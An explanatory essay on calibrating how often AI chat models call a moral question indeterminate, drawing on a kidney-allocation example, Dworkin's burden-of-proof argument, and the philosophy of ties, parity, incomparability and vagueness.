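# Calibrating how often an AI says that a moral question has no right answer

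## What it means to say a moral question has no right answer

Some philosophers think that some moral questions have no single right answer, although people who ask them usually assume there is one, even if nobody knows it. Two options may be equally good, or so different in kind that neither counts as better. Such a question is *indeterminate*, and a *no-answer claim* is a statement that a particular question is indeterminate. AI chat assistants built on large language models can make no-answer claims too often or too seldom, and it is hard to tell which they are doing.

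### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A is younger and has no dependants. Patient B is older and has two dependants.

The case is a simplified version of one that McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, put to people in the United States whom they recruited online. They described pairs of imaginary patients by age, drinking and number of dependent children, and asked who should receive the kidney. Participants learned that the operation almost always succeeds and that a patient who goes without will probably die within a year. In general they favoured younger patients over older ones, and patients with more dependants over patients with fewer. With A and B, those two tendencies pull in opposite directions. (The scenario isolates a conflict of values. McElfresh and colleagues did not intend it as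 guidance for real transplant policy.)

When a user asks which patient should get the kidney, a model could give any of these replies:

- "A should get it."
- "I am not sure."
- "People disagree about this."
- "Neither choice is the right one."

The verdict is about the patients and the strength of their claims. "I am not sure" is about the model's own grasp of the matter, and "people disagree" is about public or expert opinion, which a survey could check. The last reply is about the patients again. It can sound modest, but it is as bold as the verdict, because it denies that A is the right choice and denies the same of B. Each reply can be true while the other three are false:

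| Reply | A situation in which only this reply is true |
|---|---|
| "A should get it" | A's extra years of life outweigh B's dependants. The model has good grounds for thinking so and is confident, and informed people agree. |
| "I am not sure" | B should get it, and informed people agree on that, but the model has not worked out which consideration weighs more. |
| "People disagree about this" | B should get it, and the model is confident of this for good reasons, but half the public would choose A. |
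| "Neither choice is the right one" | The two claims balance. The model recognises this, and so does everyone else: they would all flip a coin. |

"Neither choice is the right one" here means that there is no *single* right choice. Letting the kidney go to waste would still plainly be wrong. The phrase leaves open whether either choice would be acceptable or both would be wrong, and whether the claims are exactly equal or can't be ranked for some other reason.

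Some of the replies are compatible. A model can consistently answer that A should get the kidney and add that many people would choose B. Only the verdict and the claim that there is no right answer contradict each other. But writers easily move from saying that people disagree to saying that there is no right answer. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it writes rules for its models' behaviour, contrasts mathematics with areas "where there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". The phrase could mean that no answer is correct, or that one is correct and not everyone accepts it. The difference may not matter much for most of OpenAI's purposes, but it matters a great deal when a model has to choose between the third reply and the fourth.

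In *Objectivity and Truth*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1996) insisted on distinguishing uncertainty ("I am not sure") from indeterminacy ("there is no answer"). Failing to find an answer does not by itself show that there is none, though that conclusion is just as tempting.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement between people from hesitation within one person. A population could split evenly between A and B even if everyone in it felt certain. McElfresh and colleagues point out that a participant in the kidney surveys who hesitates and picks "flip a coin" may do so because the patients look too similar, because both options seem bad or both seem attractive, or because each patient is ahead on a different attribute. Some people pick it because they do not want to play God. Only some of these reasons resemble a belief that no answer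 is right.

A model can also decline to give a view. Such *reticence* is different from claiming that the question has no right answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself and still count as honest. But it rules out being deliberately vague to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". By that standard, a model that has a view on the kidney case may withhold it, but may not pretend that the case has no right answer.

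### Clear, contested and indeterminate cases

A *clear case* is a moral question with a right answer that there is strong reason to accept, such as whether a teenager may torment a neighbour's dog for fun. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of test cases for the moral reasoning of language models, mostly grades how a model reasons. But its rules can require a definite answer where all reasonable arguments support the same one, as with serious harm to others and no competing moral consideration.

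The kidney example becomes fairly clear with one change. Give the two dependants to A instead of B, and A is now both younger and responsible for a family. When one patient is better on every listed attribute, Dickerson and colleagues report, more than 90% of respondents typically choose that patient. (Agreement on that scale does not prove the majority right, and someone who thinks age should never count will object to the whole exercise.)

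In a *contested case*, informed people disagree. For example, a friend gives you a jumper you dislike, and you say you love it. Many people think this white lie is fine, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, and some think it is a small wrong. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to tell white lies, but they present this as a stricter standard than much of human ethics, with reasons specific to an AI that talks to a very large number of people. Their rule therefore doesn't settle whether your lie about the jumper was wrong, though one side may well be correct.

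An example of an *indeterminate case* is a parent with one spare concert ticket and two children who are equally keen, equally well behaved and equally overdue a treat. It is hard to see what could make either child the right choice. Philosophers call choices with this structure symmetrical dilemmas when the stakes are moral, and many accept a coin flip as a way to resolve them, according to McElfresh and colleagues. In the kidney version, two patients are the same age, have the same number of dependants and do not differ in any other way. A claim that a question has no right answer covers only that question, and related questions may have clear answers. The parent still should not auction the ticket to whichever child offers more pocket money, and the surgeon should not take a bribe.

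The three labels can overlap. A question can be both contested and indeterminate, because "contested" describes what people think and "indeterminate" describes whether there is a right answer. The original choice between A and B looks contested, and a model would have to judge whether it is also indeterminate before giving the fourth reply.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A model *overclaims indeterminacy* when it makes a no-answer claim about a question that has a right answer, for example by saying that no view about tormenting the dog is correct. It *overclaims certainty* when it presents one answer as right even though the question is indeterminate or the model's grounds are too weak for the confidence it expresses. An example is saying that the elder child must get the ticket.

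An AI that says a moral question has no right answer when it does have one can talk a user out of a sound moral belief, or give someone who is about to do harm a reason to stop thinking. The opposite error is to treat one answer as right when several are defensible. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model which gives the same recommendation every time will make one defensible option look authoritative and hide the others from the people the decision affects.

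Models also overclaim certainty on questions that involve no moral controversy. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers questions about preferences that provably cannot be settled from the information supplied. Models often answered anyway by relying on assumptions they had not been given. For example, a model might complete a partial ranking alphabetically. Giving models an explicit option to express uncertainty fixed this in some settings but not in others, so part of the problem seems to be that models fail to notice that the question is open.

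Changing how readily a model says that a moral question has no right answer tends to reduce one error while increasing the other. Suppose 30 of 100 moral questions are indeterminate. A cautious model says that 10 of the 100 have no right answer and is correct about 9, so it wrongly dismisses 1 question that has an answer and misses 21 indeterminate ones. After its developers lower the threshold, it says that 40 have no right answer and is correct about 25. It now misses only 5 indeterminate questions but wrongly dismisses 15 that have answers. These numbers are invented, but medical screening involves a similar tradeoff, where a more sensitive threshold detects more disease but gives more healthy people false positives. To reduce both errors together, developers have to make the model better at distinguishing indeterminate questions from those with answers.

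In an experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, models learned to hesitate, but were much worse at learning when to. The experiment used four openly available models that had never chosen the coin flip in the kidney task, and trained them further on decisions by 132 people, some of whom had flipped coins. Afterwards the models flipped coins fairly often. But more than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the choices where the person had flipped. No model could match these decisions perfectly, because individual people hesitate erratically, and a person's coin flip is weak evidence that the patients' claims were tied.

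If a model always replied "I am not sure", the reply would be false whenever the model had strong grounds for an answer. A user who asked about the dog, for example, would be misled about the state of the evidence. The reply would avoid both errors only in the narrow sense that it asserts nothing about the patients.

### Calibration, and the missing answer key

*Calibration* is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only half of those days, her 70% forecasts are overconfident, and if it rains on nine in ten, they are underconfident. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, because a single dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain.

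Good forecasts must also distinguish between cases, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Likewise, a model might be calibrated on average even if it gave the dog, the jumper and the concert ticket the same chance of indeterminacy.

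Askell and colleagues list calibration among the parts of honesty they want from Claude, and ask it to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. That is a match between what the model expresses and what it holds. The forecaster has to meet a further test, a match between her confidence and the weather. A model could report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong far too often. Askell and colleagues do ask for more than faithful reporting, since they want the confidence to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and they extend the aim to ethics, where they hope for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethical positions are views about what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.)

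To apply the forecaster's test to no-answer claims, we would gather every question for which the model put the chance of indeterminacy at 80% and check whether about 80% of them had no single right answer. A forecaster's record is easy to check because by the next morning it has either rained or not, but no one can look up whether a moral question was tied. If a hospital gave the kidney to A and researchers followed everyone involved for thirty years, they could report how long A lived and how B's family fared. Those facts might correct mistaken predictions that had influenced the choice, but the researchers could not tell from them whether A's extra years and B's responsibilities had balanced.

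Anyone can construct a case like the concert ticket, where symmetry all but guarantees a tie, or one like the dog, where doubt would be plainly unreasonable. A model that fails on these has a problem whatever the correct theory of ethics turns out to be. Many other cases, including the original choice between A and B, fall between these two kinds and offer no such guarantee. Researchers can score a model's probabilities on them against a substitute for the missing answer key, such as the share of people who choose A. The score then measures how well the model predicts people's choices, which may or may not indicate whether the question has an answer.

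### How a model acquires its habits

A chat model's usual way of handling moral questions comes from its training, which has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, and so picks up both confident moral judgments and refusals to judge. Its developers then turn it into an assistant. They give it example answers to imitate. They also collect people's ratings of rival answers and adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, they write rules for good answers, which inform the examples and the ratings. OpenAI intended the first draft of its rules, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who create such feedback. Models now do part of this work themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new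 constitution*, Claude uses its constitution to generate practice conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train later versions.

Small choices at this stage can make a model more likely to give one of the four replies. The default behaviours in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, included "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". A rater who had these headings in mind might well prefer a kidney answer that lists considerations on each side and ends by saying there is no right choice over one that argues for A, even though none of the headings tells a model to treat contested questions as unanswerable. OpenAI has since revised the rules repeatedly. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported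 premises. If neither patient is the right choice, the question "Which patient is the right choice?" arguably contains a false premise.

Good rules do not guarantee that a model learns the intended habit, either. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it was trained on. A model that earned high ratings for no-answer replies to questions like the one about the concert ticket may have learned to recognise ties, or it may have learned to reply that way whenever a question sounds moral. In the second case, it will give the same reply to the question about the dog.

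## Uncertainty and the burden of proof for "no right answer"

In the last part of his 1996 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Dworkin attacked the *default thesis*, the view that we should call a question indeterminate whenever the case for every other answer falls short. On this view, if nobody can show that patient A should get the kidney, and nobody can show that patient B should, we should conclude that neither choice is right. People often treat "there is no right answer" as the safe thing to say when an argument has stalled like this.

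### The argument in steps

Dworkin's own example is abortion, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If you have thought about whether abortion is wrong and no side persuades you, you may say that you are uncertain. You need no further reason.
2. "I am uncertain whether abortion is wrong" is consistent with there being an answer. "It is neither true nor false that abortion is wrong" is not.
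3. So being unpersuaded, which is all you need in order to claim uncertainty, does not entitle you to say that there is no answer.
4. A no-answer claim is therefore a third position on abortion, alongside "it is wrong" and "it is not wrong". Anyone who holds it needs reasons, just as the other two parties do.
5. Those reasons must be moral ones, because they are reasons for thinking that no moral consideration settles the matter.

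The argument depends on the difference between having no reason to believe either answer and having a reason to believe that no such reasons exist. In an earlier article on law, Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, compared hard legal cases with the question of whether Richard III murdered the princes. We are unsure whether he did, and it doesn't follow that there is no fact about it. (The comparison shows that the inference is bad in general. It doesn't show that morality resembles history, where everyone already accepts that something or other happened.)

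Dworkin asked only that people who say a moral question has no right answer accept the same burden of proof as everyone else. He thought that people on all sides of a deep moral question usually end up relying on convictions they can't prove.

### Bafflement and disagreement

The default thesis has two versions. In the first-personal version, you infer from your own bafflement that a question has no right answer. Dworkin imagines being bewildered about abortion. Some arguments make it seem wicked when he is in one mood, others make it seem acceptable when he is in another, and he has no stable sense of which are better. According to the default thesis, he should conclude that there is no right answer, only different ones. He replies that so far he has learned only about the state of his own thinking.

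In the third-personal version, an observer hears one person say that abortion is wicked and another say that it isn't, and infers from their disagreement that the question has no right answer. But "no right answer" is a third view, which someone else in the dispute might already hold. The observer needs as much argument for that view as for either of the others.

In a later exchange with his critics, Dworkin (1997) accepted that disagreement should make us more tentative, but denied that it counts in itself as an argument against what we think. On that account, someone who learns that half the public would choose B might properly move from "A should get the kidney" to "I am not sure", but would need some other reason to conclude that "neither choice is the right one".

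### When uncertainty calls for caution

The two claims also have different consequences for action. Dworkin cites the Catholic Church's position that doubt about the moral status of a fetus is itself a reason to oppose abortion, because abortion would be a terrible mistake if the fetus did have a person's right to life. That argument might persuade someone who is uncertain, but it can't persuade someone who is convinced that the question has no right answer, because they don't think there is anything to be mistaken about. They might still have other grounds for a position on the law, such as the belief that a state should not restrict liberty by taking sides on an indeterminate issue.

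Few people should be completely convinced that the question has no answer, though. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the question is indeterminate, a 10% chance that a fetus is a person, and a 10% chance that a fetus is not. The Church's argument still applies to the 10% chance that a fetus is a person, whatever weight that chance deserves. A no-answer claim removes the need for caution only to the extent that the person making it is entitled to be sure. When one of the possible errors would be grave, a mistaken no-answer claim is worse than a mistaken "I am not sure" because it takes away the listener's reason to stop and check.

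Even a correct no-answer claim leaves open what to do. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, treats this as a separate problem: what guidance can moral theory give someone when it is indeterminate what they ought to do? In Dworkin's example, Congress orders a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. If the aesthetic question has no answer, the officials still have to decide what to build, and they can reasonably consider what the public thinks or which statue would do more for the arts. A hospital with one kidney must also decide, and if the patients' claims don't settle who should get it, the hospital has to ask what a fair procedure would be.

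### What a good reason looks like

Dworkin made a no-answer claim of his own about Picasso and Beethoven. He was willing to rank Picasso above Braque, another great painter, and to defend the ranking by citing Picasso's originality and range. But he denied that either Picasso or Beethoven was the greater genius, or that they were exactly equal.

His reason was that he saw artistic achievement as a response to a particular situation and tradition, so comparisons across traditions can only be rough. On this view, we can place Shakespeare above Jasper Johns, but we can't rank the very greatest figures of different genres. He admitted that he might change his mind about this. It is still the right kind of reason, because it explains why the comparison works for Picasso and Braque but not for Picasso and Beethoven, which saying "it's a hard question" would not have explained.

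The moral example is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play buries her brother in defiance of the king. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, will think there was a right choice for her even if nobody can now work it out. So anyone who thinks Antigone would have done wrong whatever she chose must have rejected utilitarianism, along with many other moral theories. They may believe that when duties of different kinds conflict, neither lapses. That is a serious view and could be correct, but it is a claim about what morality is like, and it needs as much argument as the utilitarian's.

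### Can a failed search be evidence?

Tormin, in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, thinks that Dworkin asks more of one side than of the others. Someone convinced by the case for abortion can justifiably say that it is not wrong, and someone convinced by the opposite case can justifiably say that it is. But if a woman examines both cases carefully, concludes that neither is good enough, and can explain why, Dworkin would call her merely uncertain. Tormin asks why her conviction doesn't entitle her to a firm conclusion, as theirs does.

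Someone who believes that all the arguments she has examined fail could still be missing a better one. To claim that the question has no right answer, she has to believe that there is nothing to find. Tormin quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that this further step may sometimes be justified. On his view, a person who fails to find conclusive reasons "even after due investigation" may be able to conclude, given the nature of the problem and of the values involved, that the reasons can't be ranked.

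Raz seems right about this, and an example with invented numbers shows when failing to find an answer is a good reason to conclude that there is none. Suppose that 80 out of 100 hard moral questions have a right answer and 20 do not. An investigator who never accepts a wrong answer finds the right one half the time when it exists. She solves 40 questions and leaves 60 open, and only 20 of those 60, or a third, have no answer. A much better investigator, who finds 95% of the answers that exist, solves 76 and leaves 24 open, of which 20, or about 83%, have no answer. Failing to find an answer is therefore much stronger evidence of indeterminacy for the second investigator than for the first.

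A failed search can support the claim that a question has no answer if there is good reason to think the search would have found one had it existed. Such a reason meets Dworkin's request for something more than bafflement. Likewise, if well-informed people have argued in good conditions for a long time, and there is reason to think they would have converged on an answer if one existed, their failure to converge is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people converge when there is an answer, and nobody has a reliable figure for moral questions.

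Tormin's other main argument appeals to modesty. He says that human reason has limits, and that insisting on a right answer leaves too little room to see one's opponents as reasonable. But the limits of reason are grounds for suspecting that we have missed an answer. Tormin writes that there would be no indeterminacy if we were omniscient, so he seems to be describing ignorance. And two historians can disagree about Richard III and regard each other as perfectly reasonable while both accept that one of them is wrong.

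Tormin more plausibly doubts that many people hold the default thesis in the form Dworkin attacks. Isaiah Berlin, a pluralist whom Dworkin criticised, thought only that *some* conflicts between values have no solution, so the default thesis caricatures his view. But it fairly describes a habit that a person or a model could fall into without holding any theory.

### Sceptics about moral truth

*Error theorists* such as J. L. Mackie hold that no positive moral claim is true, because ordinary moral claims presuppose a kind of objective, action-guiding fact that doesn't exist. If they are right, neither "A should get the kidney" nor "B should get the kidney" is true.

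Dworkin replies that this too is a moral position. Anyone who denies that abortion is wrong is saying that it is permissible, even if they call themselves neutral. Lang (2010), in *How Far Can You Go with Quietism?*, reports an objection from three other philosophers that error theorists deny that anything is permissible, just as they deny that anything is wrong. Lang thinks the objection is unfair, because Dworkin's point is that we don't understand what it would mean for an act to be neither forbidden nor permitted. Lang's own worry concerns Dworkin's acceptance that scepticism can rest on a moral principle, such as the principle that moral claims are true only if God wills them. A sceptic could then adopt the principle that we should accept no moral claim unless some special non-natural property makes it true. Lang finds this principle implausible, but it easily turns a metaphysical doubt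 into a moral one, and the line between the two starts to look unimportant. *Ronald Dworkin and the External Sceptic* argues that we can read sceptical claims as moral claims, as Dworkin does, but that other readings are also intelligible.

These replies weaken only step 5, the demand that the reasons be moral. Mackie based his error theory on an argument about what the world contains, not on indecision about abortion. If that argument succeeds, it provides the kind of reason that the default thesis says nobody needs.

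Error theory can't justify calling the kidney question unanswerable while treating the dog as a clear case. Its argument applies equally to both, so on this theory "it is wrong to torment the dog" is untrue as well. Mackie said that his scepticism was independent of first-order moral views, meaning ordinary judgments about what is right and wrong. A sceptic who agrees can still say that tormenting the dog is wrong. But then the scepticism also leaves ordinary judgments about the kidney unchanged, and the sceptic needs an ordinary moral reason to think that neither patient has the better claim.

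*Relativists*, who think that moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a person or culture, are better able to distinguish between cases. Most sets of standards condemn tormenting a dog for fun, but a given set might not settle who gets the kidney. To show that it doesn't, the relativist has to examine those standards and find that nothing in them decides the question. If one culture's standards favour A and another's favour B, the relativist has found two relative answers.

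Otsuka (1996) describes a "modest" sceptic who agrees that torturing babies is wrong but denies that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so. He argues that strong conviction can't refute this sceptic. He suspects that many Victorians firmly believed that raw sea urchin would be disgusting even if it disgusted nobody, and their confidence did not make taste objective. If he is right, our certainty that tormenting the dog is wrong may not show that morality is independent of what people think. But the modest sceptic still agrees that it is wrong, so it remains a clear case.

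Dworkin's argument also fits at least one kind of *expressivism*, the view that moral judgments express attitudes that motivate us. Blackburn (1996), who defends such a view, accepts that moral claims can be true and holds that only values can support or undermine other values. On that account, saying that neither patient should come first is a moral position, much as favouring A is.

The best general theory for someone who wants to say that only some moral questions lack a right answer may be one on which our values themselves have gaps. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, and it lists indeterminacy among the problems with that view. Suppose that, on the kidney question, one fair and well-informed course of reflection would lead you to favour A and another would lead you to favour B, while every such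 course would lead you to condemn tormenting the dog. Then only the kidney question would be indeterminate for you. This distinction is coherent, but it depends on where reflection would lead. Feeling torn today is weak evidence that reflection could lead you to different answers, since every course of it might still end with A.

### Does Dworkin have to show that answers exist?

Several critics demand reasons from Dworkin in turn. Tormin asks why we shouldn't assume indeterminacy in deeply controversial cases until someone argues convincingly for a right answer. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* raises a similar difficulty for anyone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on us: how can you be confident that moral reality exists if your view of it is unclear?

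This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that every moral question must have an answer. "There is a right answer to this" is also a claim about the question, and it is no more true by default than its denial. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis*, is sympathetic to Dworkin but concedes that our moral talk might be in error. Guest thinks the better defence of right answers is itself a moral one, partly because giving up on truth would reduce morality to making things up. That may be a reason to believe in moral truth in general, but it does little to show that there is a right answer about the kidney. According to Tormin, Dworkin believed that most no-answer claims are really cases of ignorance, and that belief needs its own support.

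The argument against the default thesis still holds because it does not depend on the premise that answers exist. Dworkin allows in a footnote that an uncertain person may also see no good reason to think the issue is indeterminate. Such a person is unsure about all three positions, and therefore unsure whether the issue has a right answer.

Wright (2001) makes the same distinction more carefully in *On Being in a Quandary*. The sentence "She doesn't know whether A or B" is ambiguous. On the weak reading, one of the two is true and she doesn't know which, while on the strong reading she doesn't even know that one of them is true. "I am not sure who should get the kidney" can likewise mean that one patient has the better claim and the speaker can't tell which, or that the speaker can't tell whether either of them does.

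Wright would go further and object to the way Dworkin describes indeterminacy. His main example is a patch of colour on the border of red. People looking at it usually hesitate or disagree about whether it is red, rather than recognising a third status, neither red nor not red. Nobody can show that either side is wrong. Wright calls this situation a *quandary*, meaning that we don't know the answer, don't know how we might come to know it, and can give no reason to think there is a way to find out. Someone who calls the patch indeterminate in this sense takes no position on whether it is red.

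If hard moral questions are like Wright's colour patch, many people who say "there is no right answer" are overstating a quandary. It would be more accurate to say that nobody knows, or has any idea how to find out. That is a stronger claim than "I am not sure", because someone who is unsure may have good reason to think that an expert could settle the matter. But it is still a claim about what people know, so unlike a no-answer claim, it doesn't imply that those who favour A or B are mistaken.

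### What a model is entitled to say

A language model that has found good arguments for both A and B is in the position of Dworkin's bewildered thinker. So far, it has grounds to say only that it is unsure. If it has no evidence that the question has an answer, it should use the strong reading and say, "I don't know which patient should get the kidney, or whether either choice is the right one."

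To say that neither choice is right, the model would need to explain why A's extra years of life and B's responsibilities don't settle the matter. That explanation should not also rule out a right choice in the easy version of the case, where one patient is both younger and responsible for a family. Claiming that age and dependants can never bear on who should get a kidney would rule it out. An explanation is easy to give for the parent with one concert ticket, because the children are alike in every respect that seems to matter.

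A model's ability to argue both sides is poor evidence that a question has no right answer, since a fluent model can write a persuasive paragraph for almost any position. By the invented numbers above, it may be a bad investigator that leaves most questions open whether or not they have answers. One rough check is to run the same procedure on the dog case. If the model produces two balanced lists and no conclusion there too, its failure to reach a conclusion about the kidney case is very weak evidence that the case has no right answer.

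The difference can matter a great deal to the person asking. Tormin describes a woman who is considering an abortion and asks a friend, a professor of ethics, whether it would be wrong. If the professor says it would be, and is right, the woman will have to live with having done wrong if she goes ahead. If the professor says there is no correct answer, that burden is gone. A professor who is only unsure isn't entitled to impose or remove the burden, and neither is a chatbot asked the same question.

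## Exact ties, options on a par and vague comparisons

Someone who says that neither patient is the right choice for the kidney might mean that the patients' claims to it are exactly equal, that the claims are too different to rank, or that "stronger claim" is too vague a phrase to separate them. Philosophers disagree about which of these cases ever occur. The dispute affects how often a model should say that a moral question has no right answer, because exact equality is probably rare and some of the alternatives might be common.

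### Five ways to lack a single right answer

In an *exact tie*, two options are equally good, so any improvement to one makes it better than the other. The parent with one concert ticket and two equally deserving children probably faces a tie. If one child had washed the dishes last night without being asked, that would settle who gets the ticket.

A retired nurse with her Saturdays free could sit with dying patients at a hospice or teach refugees to read. Neither option seems morally better, but they don't seem equal either, because an extra ten minutes with the patients each week wouldn't oblige her to choose the hospice. The philosopher Ruth Chang would say that the options are *on a par*, meaning that we can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she explains parity by asking whether the difference in value between two options has a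 size and whether it favours one of them. When one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. When they are equally good, the size is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero but favours neither. She expects parity between options that have very different qualities but belong to the same neighbourhood of value. Two student essays might both deserve a B, for example, although one is original but undeveloped and the other is well written but derivative.

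Two options are *incomparable* when no positive comparison holds between them, not even parity. Joseph Raz, who defended incomparability, imagined someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz attributed this indignation partly to a judgment that companionship and money are incomparable. He did not think that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on whether a person takes part in particular social conventions, such as marriage.

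*Vagueness* could also leave a question without a definite answer. Suppose one politician told forty small lies and another told a single large one. The way we use "more dishonest" doesn't settle how to weigh the number of lies against their size, so it doesn't settle which politician is more dishonest. John Broome thinks that supposed cases of parity and incomparability are cases of vagueness. On his view, "better" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and in those cases it is indeterminate which option is better or whether they are equal.

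In a *strict moral dilemma*, every option is wrong. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. Such a dilemma can arise even when the options can be ranked. If one child had a slightly better chance of surviving the camp, Sophie might have more reason to save that child, yet still wrong the other child by doing so. A lasting sense of loss also doesn't show that the options couldn't be ranked. As James Griffin pointed out, what we give up may be irreplaceable even when we choose the better option.

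The nurse can choose either option with a clear conscience, but Sophie has no such option. Telling both of them only that there is no right answer would leave out this most important difference.

### The small-improvement test

The *small-improvement test* checks whether two seemingly tied options are exactly equal. Chang sets out the argument behind it roughly as follows, where V is whatever matters to the comparison and A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

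1. Judged by V, neither A nor B is the better option.
2. Judged by V, A+ beats A.
3. By the same standard, A+ still does not beat B.
4. So A and B cannot be equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

Step 4 follows because equally good options are interchangeable in comparisons. If A and B were equal, we could replace A with B in premise 2. That would make A+ better than B, which contradicts premise 3.

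In the kidney case, V is the strength of a patient's claim. Suppose you weigh A's extra years of life against B's two dependants and judge that neither claim is stronger. The doctors then find that, with the kidney, A would live a month longer than they had thought. A's claim is now a little stronger than it was. If the two claims had been exactly equal, A's would now be the stronger one, and A should get the kidney. But most people who were torn before the news would presumably still be torn after it. If they are right that A is still not ahead, the original claims were not exactly equal, and may have been on a par or incomparable.

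The improvement has to be a suitable size. If a month is too little to notice, we can try three, but ten extra years would probably put A ahead even if the claims had been on a par. The improvement also has to concern something that already mattered, so we would learn nothing by adding that A sings well.

If someone favours option A over option B after a small improvement to A, that doesn't prove the two were exactly equal before. The person may have slightly favoured A all along. Raz also allowed that two options might not be equal, with neither better than the other, even though any improvement to one would make it the better option.

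### Why ignorance and vagueness look the same

Suppose that A would gain three more years from the kidney than B would. The question is then how many extra years of life B's two dependants should outweigh. Suppose the plausible answers run from two years to five. (These numbers are invented.) Three of those answers give these rankings:

| Extra years that B's dependants outweigh | Ranking, strongest claim first |
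|---|---|
| Two | A with the extra month, then A, then B |
| Exactly three | A with the extra month, then A and B level |
| Five | B, then A with the extra month, then A |

If the patients are exactly tied, only the middle row is correct, and the extra month decides the case. The other theories all predict, for different reasons, that we will keep hesitating.

- **Ignorance:** One answer is correct and we don't know which. The extra month makes a difference only if the correct figure lies between three years and three years and one month, and we can't tell whether it does.
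- **Vagueness:** No answer is definitely correct, because the meaning of "stronger claim" doesn't settle how to trade years against dependants. It is definitely true that the extra month improves A's claim, since every row agrees on that. It is not definitely true or false that it puts A ahead of B.
- **Parity:** More than one of the rankings may be a reasonable way to prefer one patient to the other, and the extra month doesn't change that.
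- **Incomparability:** Years and dependants have no rate of exchange, so it was a mistake to draw up the table.

Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument doesn't establish incomparability, because it doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better". Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, goes further and points out that hesitation doesn't conclusively rule out equality. The patients might be exactly tied, and the extra month might therefore put A ahead, without our being able to tell. To rule out a tie, we need to be entitled to premise 3, that A is still *not* ahead, and being unsure whether A is ahead doesn't entitle us to it. Still, only one figure in the range from two years to five would produce a tie, so if we really can't narrow the range, a tie is very unlikely.

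### The case that one patient must be ahead or level

We may hesitate because there is a complete ranking that we can't see. *Epistemicists* about vague language hold that even a word like "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On that view, there could be an exact number of years that B's dependants outweigh.

Chang replies with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. Suppose you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so there is nothing left to find out. Chang argues that if the pattern can arise here without ignorance, we shouldn't assume that ignorance explains it elsewhere. For other choices, she asks only for practical certainty, which is enough confidence given what is at stake. You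 can keep walking to work if you're fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in the car.

That standard is hard to meet in the kidney case. Nobody is the authority on whose claim is stronger, and a patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die. Chang's reply shows that ignorance isn't the only possible explanation, but ignorance remains a strong candidate for many moral questions.

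Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend the view that if two things can be assessed for some quality, either one has more of it or they have it equally. Their evidence comes from ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would fail if the papers could be on a par or incomparable. Likewise, if someone told you that A's claim to a kidney wasn't as strong as B's, you would conclude that B's was stronger.

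They also rely on the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose two careers as a clarinettist differ by $10 a year, and the better-paid one only just counts as good while the other only just doesn't. Anyone persuaded by small-improvement arguments would expect some legal career to be neither better than, worse than nor equal to either of them. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career, and if it isn't, it is worse than the better-paid one. This assumes that the legal career either is or isn't good, even if it is vague which. The same argument applies at the line between good and very good, and at any other such line. Defenders of parity or incomparability must either give up a principle that looks obvious or accept that no option can be on a par or incomparable with two others that fall on opposite sides of such a line.

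Dorr and colleagues explain away the opposite intuition by appealing to vagueness. People sometimes say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either. They mean that he isn't *definitely* either. Likewise, someone who says that neither patient has the stronger claim, and that the claims aren't equal, may mean only that neither claim is definitely stronger and that the two aren't definitely equal. On this view, "neither choice is the right one" is nearly always false if taken strictly, while "neither choice is definitely the right one" may often be true.

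Their evidence is about what words like "better" mean. They concede that philosophers could invent a technical term that allows for incomparability, but the hospital's question was about the ordinary word.

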